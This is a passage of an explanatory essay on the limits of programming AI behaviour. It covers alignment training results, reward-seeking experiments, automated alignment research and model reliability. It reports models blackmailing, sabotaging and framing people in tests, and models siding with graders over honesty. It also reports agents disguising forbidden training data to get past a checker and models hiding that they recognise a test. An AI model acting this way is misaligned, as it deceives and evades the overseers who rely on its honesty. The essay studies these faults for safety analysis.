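The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various sets of examples and measured its average rate of misconduct on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They give the amount of data in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

| Training examples | Amount | Misconduct |
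|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI faces a temptation like those in the tests and resists it | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, and the AI discusses the ethics of its choice | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second row come about as close as anyone can to telling a trained system directly not to do something. They are about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant refusing nearly the same temptations, and training on them removed only a third of the misconduct. Most of the rest disappeared when the assistant in the transcripts also explained its reasons. Training on conversations in which the AI gave advice worked as well as training on the largest set of temptations and used a twenty-eighth of the data, although the AI in those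 conversations never faced a temptation itself.

The advice dataset worked because of the quality of its answers. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, hardly lower than with no extra training. Better answers may differ from worse ones in more than their reasoning, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

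Another drawback of training directly on the tests was that it lowered the misconduct rate on those tests but not in separate, broader audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Tightening the threshold in the square-root program until 0.0001 comes out right is a similar repair, because it fixes the tested input without ensuring that the program works for others.

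In another experiment, training on a mix of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary training conversations also helped, although none of the conversations required a tool. The earlier example would explain this, since the weight *c* can change only if tools appear in training.

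### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, developers use a grader to specify what they want. A model may learn to do what the developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains, the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

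Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. Python has two common ways to build a list, the for-loop and the more compact list comprehension. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained both on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward comprehensions while OpenAI's leaders prefer loops, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

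grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when the grader wants loops.

If the shares were 80 and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, and one that followed OpenAI's leaders would have a negative gap. The researchers needed two authorities who disagree because a model that read only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too.

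They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during training. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, the gap stayed close to zero, so the training had not made the model more obedient in general.

Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern with honesty, which matters more than coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it then needs to finish the task. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents described graders as rewarding honesty or finishing the task. This made little difference for the early version.

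The researchers checked the method on models whose habits they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat for rewards, and its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The experiment shows that training can steadily improve a model's scores while moving it away from what the developers wanted the scores to measure. It doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, because the versions tested had no safety training. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answered 4.

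Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing such a model may only teach it more about what graders reward, and that its good scores on safety tests would be weak evidence that it is safe. Wiener feared that people would give a machine a colourful imitation of the purpose they wanted, and a grader is an imitation of this kind.

### Repairs by trial and error

If developers can measure a fault, they can often reduce it without knowing its cause. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to AI agents. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery and making claims that a source doesn't support, in small models with 2 to 7 billion weights. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half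 an hour and checked its scores on three to five tests.

The agents never saw the test questions, and a method that failed to improve results on even one of the tests got an overall score of zero. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a further test the agents knew nothing about. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over, which agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found about drilling.

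Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result shows the value of rapid trial and error more than any superior insight.

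The repairs also had a side effect, so Minsky's warning about patches seems to apply to weights as well. An automatic check rejected methods that clearly harmed a model's other abilities, but scores for following instructions still fell for all ten winning methods, in five cases by about 10 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to be noise, but if the repairs had made no difference to this ability, ten drops out of ten would be about as likely as ten heads in a row, or roughly 1 in 1,000.

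### Ghosts and white boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ghosts in the Machine*, argued that people misunderstand what it means to program an AI. He gives the example of a student whose program printed the totals for apples and carrots before calculating them. When someone pointed this out, the student replied that the right solution was logical, so the computer should put the instructions in the right order. Yudkowsky thinks people imagine AI the same way, as if the program were giving orders to a little ghost in the machine that can see what they obviously mean. But "there is no ghost who looks over the instructions", so the AI's makers have to build whatever it needs to see the obvious.

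Training has made part of this argument out of date. Yudkowsky expected programmers to have to work out the structure of such abilities themselves. Yet a present-day language model would probably put the confused student's lines in the right order, though nobody wrote rules for working out what such a student means. The argument about obedience holds up better. The part of Grok that interpreted xAI's instructions was a set of weights that xAI's own training had produced. If those weights interpret "keep it engaging" badly, Grok has no separate, loyal part that would notice the company can't have meant that. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow trained systems instead of crafting them, and so may get drives that nobody asked for.

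Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope took nearly the opposite view in their essay *AI is Easy to Control* (2023). They called AI systems white boxes because developers can read and change every weight, which nobody can do with the connections in a person's brain. Gradient descent uses this access to adjust the whole system towards the behaviour developers reward. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, they wrote, "gradient descent will notice this and make it less likely" (quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*). They reasoned that training could put the machinery for the plot to better use.

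In a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Belrose added that the argument doesn't depend on AI systems resembling language models. It applies wherever developers adjust a system's internals rather than rely on prompts or incentives. The Grok incident is therefore weak evidence against it, because it began with a prompt. Byrnes objected that even an easy technical solution might not prevent a catastrophe if developers are competing and can't coordinate, but this objection is more about controlling developers than machines.

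Højmark's experiment is a better test because reinforcement learning does adjust the system's internals. Belrose and Pope are right that training tends to break up machinery that wastes capacity. But working out what the grader rewards raises the score, so training favors that ability, and apparently strengthened it in o3. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* had already raised this objection. Developers have to find a target that is safe to optimize, then get a system that pursues the target itself rather than something that only correlated with it during training.

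Another reply, *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, objects to the term "white box" because there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them. Researchers have narrowed this gap since 2023. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the state. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that Claude sometimes recognized that it was being tested without saying so. The method rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so the researchers confirmed these findings by other means. Nobody could examine a person in this way,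 which is a point in Belrose and Pope's favour.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Cammarata, who wrote it, works at Goodfire, a company that does this kind of research. If the hypothesis is right, developers could investigate faults much faster, but they still might not be able to predict what a whole model will do. For ten years, nobody knew whether the 744-state Riemann machine would stop, even though every one of its rules was clear.

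Anthropic's researchers have become less confident in some respects. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the interpretability team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of how models work, but has turned to more urgent problems. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Lindsey adds that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

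Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues at the same company had reported training that carried over to very different situations. Both reports can be accurate, because Kutasov's team found its successful methods by trying many datasets, and the obvious one failed. Developers can greatly change a trained system, as Belrose and Pope claimed, but they mostly have to experiment to learn how far a change will carry over. The evidence favours Yudkowsky and Soares on that point, but it doesn't settle their larger claim that the unforeseen results would be fatal in a much more capable system.

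### What is left of "just program it not to"?

Programmers can often prevent unwanted behavior in an ordinary program by adding a line of code, such as one that makes a square-root program reject negative numbers instead of running forever. Developers can't add such a line to a model's weights. They can put a prohibition in the prompt, but the weights determine how the model responds to it. They can also train the model on examples of good conduct. The simplest version of this training reduced misconduct from 22 to 15 percent.

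The advice still works for the ordinary code around the model. Chen and colleagues kept their hidden test data away from the agents "by the operating system rather than by trust". For several other rules, they relied on instructions and had a separate copy of Claude check whether the agents followed them. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 39 involved cheating. In most of these, an agent retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score, but some agents planned to disguise forbidden training data so that the checker would approve it. None of the kinds of cheating that Chen and colleagues describe involved reading the hidden data.

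Developers can write code that stops an AI system from opening a file, sending an email or running for longer than an hour. This works only for actions that code can recognize, and an email is much easier to detect than a lie. A system without access to email can't blackmail anyone by email, but it also can't do a job that requires email. The code must also have no exploitable flaws, which becomes harder to ensure as models get better at finding flaws in software.

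### When correction is enough

Developers can rarely foresee the results of training, so they depend on correcting faults afterwards. This was enough for OpenAI's goblin problem because anybody could see the fault, it hurt no one, and OpenAI could spend months looking for the cause. xAI noticed its problem within hours and could switch Grok off, but it couldn't undo the effect on people who had already read Grok's output.

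Tests let developers correct a model before it hurts anyone. Because Kyle is fictional, Anthropic could repeat the test in which Claude blackmailed him until it found better training. A good test gives developers much of the benefit of foresight if its situations resemble those the model will meet. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if people have been catching today's faults by looking at what models do, but can't count on catching later ones that way.

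Correction fails if nobody notices the fault or if the first instance does irreparable harm. If a model behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, developers see no fault to correct until the grader is gone. Developers who can adjust every weight still need some sign of when to do it, as Wiener's factory owner did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot work on a fault that is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

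*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies this worry to safety research. If AI agents do the research, they will produce an overall estimate of how safe the next generation of AI agents will be. The paper argues that this estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. After a failed test, researchers know that something needs fixing, but an overly optimistic estimate gives them reason to go ahead. They might discover the mistake only after releasing the model, when it may be too late to correct it.

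## Can computers be made to do anything?

Developers of trained systems often get the behaviour they want by trying one dataset or reward after another, and sometimes they don't get it at all. People who say that computers can be made to do anything seem to promise more than this. The saying sounds plausible partly because it can express any of four claims:

- A computer can carry out any procedure that any other computer can carry out.
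- If someone describes exactly what a machine should do, a programmer can make a machine do it.
- If people understand how to do something, they can program a computer to do it.
- For any behaviour that people want from a computer, they can find a text that reliably produces it.

Only the last claim would justify the confidence of Weizenbaum's compulsive programmers. The other claims are easier to defend, but even together they don't imply it.

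Suppose a post office wants a computer to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. A scanner divides each digit into 20 rows of 20 squares and records whether each square is black or white. A program could match an experienced clerk by using a table that lists every possible picture with the clerk's answer. Any computer with enough memory could run this program, but nobody could write the table, because there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible pictures, a number with 121 digits. An exact description of a 4 would lead to a shorter program, but the clerks can't give one. They might say that a 4 is open at the top, but many people close theirs.

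The post office still has no program, even though the machine could run one, a programmer could write it if given an exact description, and the clerks can recognize a 4. Even the table would not be quite what the post office wants, because clerks misread some digits and the letter should go to the address the sender meant.

### "Considerations of speed apart"

Turing pointed out that one digital computer, with the right program, can imitate any other, so "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each new task. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI research, accepted this. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he adds that a computer can in principle reproduce any process that people can write out as instructions for handling separate symbols.

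The post office's only problem is speed. Dreyfus cites H. J. Bremermann's estimate of the most that any gram of matter can compute in a second. By this estimate, a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process fewer than 10⁹³ bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1). The post office's table would have more than 10¹²⁰ entries.

AI researchers knew that being able to do something in principle could mean little in practice. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) quotes two of them who compared themselves to pioneers on the edge of a new continent. They wrote that they could in principle cut down any tree, but that trees several miles in girth would "take discouragingly long".

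### Von Neumann's reply

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to design some of the first electronic computers, gave a talk about them in Princeton. Someone in the audience suggested that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann replied that if the questioner would tell him "precisely what it is that a machine cannot do", he could always make a machine that did just that. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who was there, calls this a beautiful answer in *Probability Theory* (2003).

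According to von Neumann's reply, an exact description of thinking would be enough to build a machine that thinks, and sceptics who can't give one will struggle to say what machines lack. A description of every step is nearly a program already, but a description of only the result may ask for something impossible. For example, the halting theorem shows that no machine can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, even though the request is perfectly precise. Two rivals can also each ask, just as precisely, for a chess program that always beats the other's, but they can't both get one.

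Some exact requests can be met in principle but not in practice. Someone in Princeton could have asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A machine that tried every possible text in turn would eventually have found one, but the search would have taken longer than von Neumann's lifetime.

Jaynes makes a more careful claim, that machines can in principle perform any operation except those we can't describe in detail or that would take infinitely many steps. He expects some readers to object by citing undecidable problems, and answers that the human brain exists and does think. This is a fair answer about thinking, because people think without solving the halting problem, but it doesn't address requests that no brain can meet.

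Jaynes concludes that the only real obstacle to building thinking machines is that people don't know exactly what thinking consists of. Samuel took a similar view in Burck's *Fortune* article. He liked to say that the computer's limitations were in man, not in the machine.

### Does understanding a task make it programmable?

In the pages of his 1976 book that Natalie quotes, Weizenbaum objects to the idea that if the obstacle is a lack of understanding, people who understand a task should be able to program it. He argues that people always understand things to a certain level, never completely. For example, actuaries use mathematical tools whose foundations they almost certainly neither understand nor care about. Everyone who makes change uses arithmetic, but very few people know its axioms.

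Weizenbaum (1967) had made a related point nine years earlier in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, which describes further work on ELIZA, his program for holding conversations. He argues that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that neither people nor machines can understand anything absolutely.

Making change shows how someone can understand a task well enough to do it but not well enough to program it. Suppose an American cashier always hands over the most valuable coin that doesn't exceed the amount still owed, so that 30 cents is a quarter and a nickel. This rule uses as few coins as possible as long as the drawer holds quarters, dimes, nickels and pennies. If the nickels run out, the rule gives a quarter and five pennies, although three dimes would do. A cashier would probably notice and use the dimes, even without ever having thought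 about exceptions to the rule, but a program that contained only the rule would give the pennies.

Weizenbaum therefore treats programming as a test of understanding. People who say they understand something well enough to program it are making "a boast that may well be falsified by experience". If they fail, someone can always reply that they hadn't really understood it. On that reading, "understand" just means "understand well enough to program", and nobody can use the claim to predict which programs they will be able to write.

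He also rejects the opposite belief, that people can program only what they thoroughly understand. He says people usually program for the same reason they write, "in order to come to understand". Few designers of any kind can imagine their work so completely that it shows them no flaws once they make it. Running a program can reveal such flaws, for instance when it pays a customer in pennies. Compulsive programmers experiment too, but they would add a special case for 30 cents without learning anything about coins.

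### Dreyfus and the rules of skill

Dreyfus thought that some abilities would fail Weizenbaum's test however hard people tried, because no set of rules captures them. He traced the opposite view to Plato, who held that people who can't turn their skill into explicit instructions have only belief, not knowledge. Plato included cooks, who go by taste.

One of Dreyfus's examples is riding a bicycle. A rider stays upright by steering along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curves are four times as gentle. Riders don't follow this rule consciously, and Dreyfus sees no reason to think that they follow it unconsciously. The rule describes what a successful rider achieves but doesn't explain how the rider does it.

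AI researchers could answer that a computer doesn't have to work as people do. They would need only a set of rules that describes the behaviour and a computer that uses those rules to reproduce it. Dreyfus doubts both parts of this answer. He accepts that human bodies obey the laws of physics, but researchers wanted rules for handling meanings. They weren't proposing to calculate the motion of everything in a brain, and he uses Bremermann's estimate to suggest that they never could.

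Dreyfus uses the sentence "The idea is in the pen" to show why such rules might not exist. In a conversation about promising authors, people find this odd but understand it. He imagines a computer with rules about the size of things that fit into pig pens, playpens and fountain pens. An idea isn't a physical object, so the computer could only reject the sentence or guess. "Programmed behavior is either arbitrary or strictly rulelike", he writes, while a native speaker can make sense of a usage that falls under no rule.

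Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, had already attacked Dreyfus's way of arguing. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a reply to earlier papers by Dreyfus, Papert accuses him of concluding that a problem is unsolvable whenever one particular algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, fails to solve it.

Dreyfus worried about how long a computer takes to find an item in a long list, as if it had to check every item in turn. But if the list is in alphabetical order, a program can look at the middle item, discard the half that can't contain the one it needs, and repeat. This finds one item among a million in about 20 steps.

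Papert grants that computers have limits. Nobody can program one to draw a round square, for example, but people can't draw one either. He adds that knowing a limit exists doesn't help researchers unless someone can say where it is. He also complains that Dreyfus treats whether computers can play chess as a yes-or-no question, when some can play to some degree and a machine with a million times the capacity might play better. A chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

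Papert is right that Dreyfus's inability to imagine rules for understanding the sentence about the pen didn't prove that no program could understand it. But Dreyfus was closer to the truth about whether programmers would ever write such rules down, since they never did.

### Doing what nobody could specify

A present-day language model can explain what "The idea is in the pen" means. The program that runs it only does arithmetic, so it follows rules as strictly as Dreyfus said a program must, but none of those rules is about pens. Dreyfus had assumed that a machine following strict rules would need a rule for the word "in".

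The post office can solve its problem the same way, without anyone having to define a 4. It can collect thousands of scanned digits, ask clerks to label them, and train a model until its answers match theirs.

Burck's article describes an early machine of this kind, Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognize letters and numbers by strengthening its connections after successful responses. Burck nevertheless wrote that people had to tell a computer what to do and, in minute detail, how to do it. Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that could act independently of people. He thought the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night, and he expected the odds to improve only as people understood thinking better.

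Developers have since trained systems that hold conversations and prove theorems, without first having to work out how thinking works. Samuel also predicted that people's control over a mechanical brain would grow with their understanding of it. That still seems right, but it is less reassuring than it was in 1964, because the capabilities of these systems have advanced much further than people's understanding of them.

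The clearest case is a mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down in a finite time, with speeds growing without limit. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that the flow can break down and a formal version in Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, using a model the company had not released. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours.

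The credit is in dispute. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had exploited leaked details of their research. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that, by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's account, OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

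If Buckmaster is right, the agents had an important hint from people, and their success is a weaker example of a machine doing what nobody knew how to do. But even with a method, the agents still had to find a proof. The dispute also doesn't affect the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's models found two months later.

Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. OpenAI's mathematicians knew how to order a search for a proof, but they couldn't have programmed the steps of the proof because they didn't know them. Halpern explains such feats by saying that somebody has worked out a new procedure. That is true only of the general methods of training models and running agents, which contain nothing about fluids. So "only what we know how to order" no longer describes a limit on what computers can do, unless "order" just means "ask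 for".

### Once, or every time

The Navier–Stokes problem suited AI agents unusually well. The request was exact, a program could check any proposed proof, and failed attempts did no harm as long as one succeeded. If 10,000 agents work independently and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995 percent.

A single agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake. Such an agent can be useless for a long job that nobody checks along the way, even though a system that nearly always fails can be good enough to find a proof.

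In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on 544 questions that are easy for people. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ only in details such as names or layout. The researchers put each question to each of 18 models six times. From the results they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries at a group, four at each question.

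| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models did best, and on average they were right on all 16 tries 86 percent of the time. Each got at least one answer right in every group, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. The gap between single tries and all 16 was wider for lower-ranked models. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2 percent of single tries but on all 16 only 63 percent of the time, partly because safety filters blocked some of its answers.

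The scores don't show how often models fail at everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong. Four people each answered the original question in every group, without calculators or other tools. They were right 91 percent of the time, less often than the best models on a single try, but nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row.

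A model that was right 97 percent of the time and made its mistakes at random would get all 16 tries right in only about 61 percent of groups. The best models did much better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions that it got right only sometimes.

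Random and consistent mistakes need different remedies. If a model is wrong one time in ten at random, asking it three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to 2.8 percent. If it always miscounts the same mugs, it will give the same wrong number each time. More reasoning also helps with some questions more than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score for all 16 tries rose from 55 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and step-by-step questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on questions about what a picture shows. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers.

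Testing a few examples wouldn't reliably reveal these faults. In most of the groups where one of the 12 best models made any mistake, it had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same question. A developer who had tried only the other three would have had little reason to expect those mistakes.

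In 42 of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, a model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. In other cases, the question was a well-known riddle with one crucial detail changed, and the model gave the textbook answer to the original, even though the request was exact and the model could presumably have answered it.

Reliability also varies between tasks that look equally suitable for a computer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks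 that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Papert's advice to ask how well a computer does something, not just whether it can, suits these results. People cannot always find a text that reliably produces the behaviour they want, because some requests are impossible. Many other requests are possible, but how close people come to finding such a text can vary greatly between tasks. OpenAI's agents failed at three-quarters of the jobs that involved writing code to run a model, and someone who had watched them monitor training runs would have had no good way to guess this. OpenAI found out by measuring each kind of task separately.
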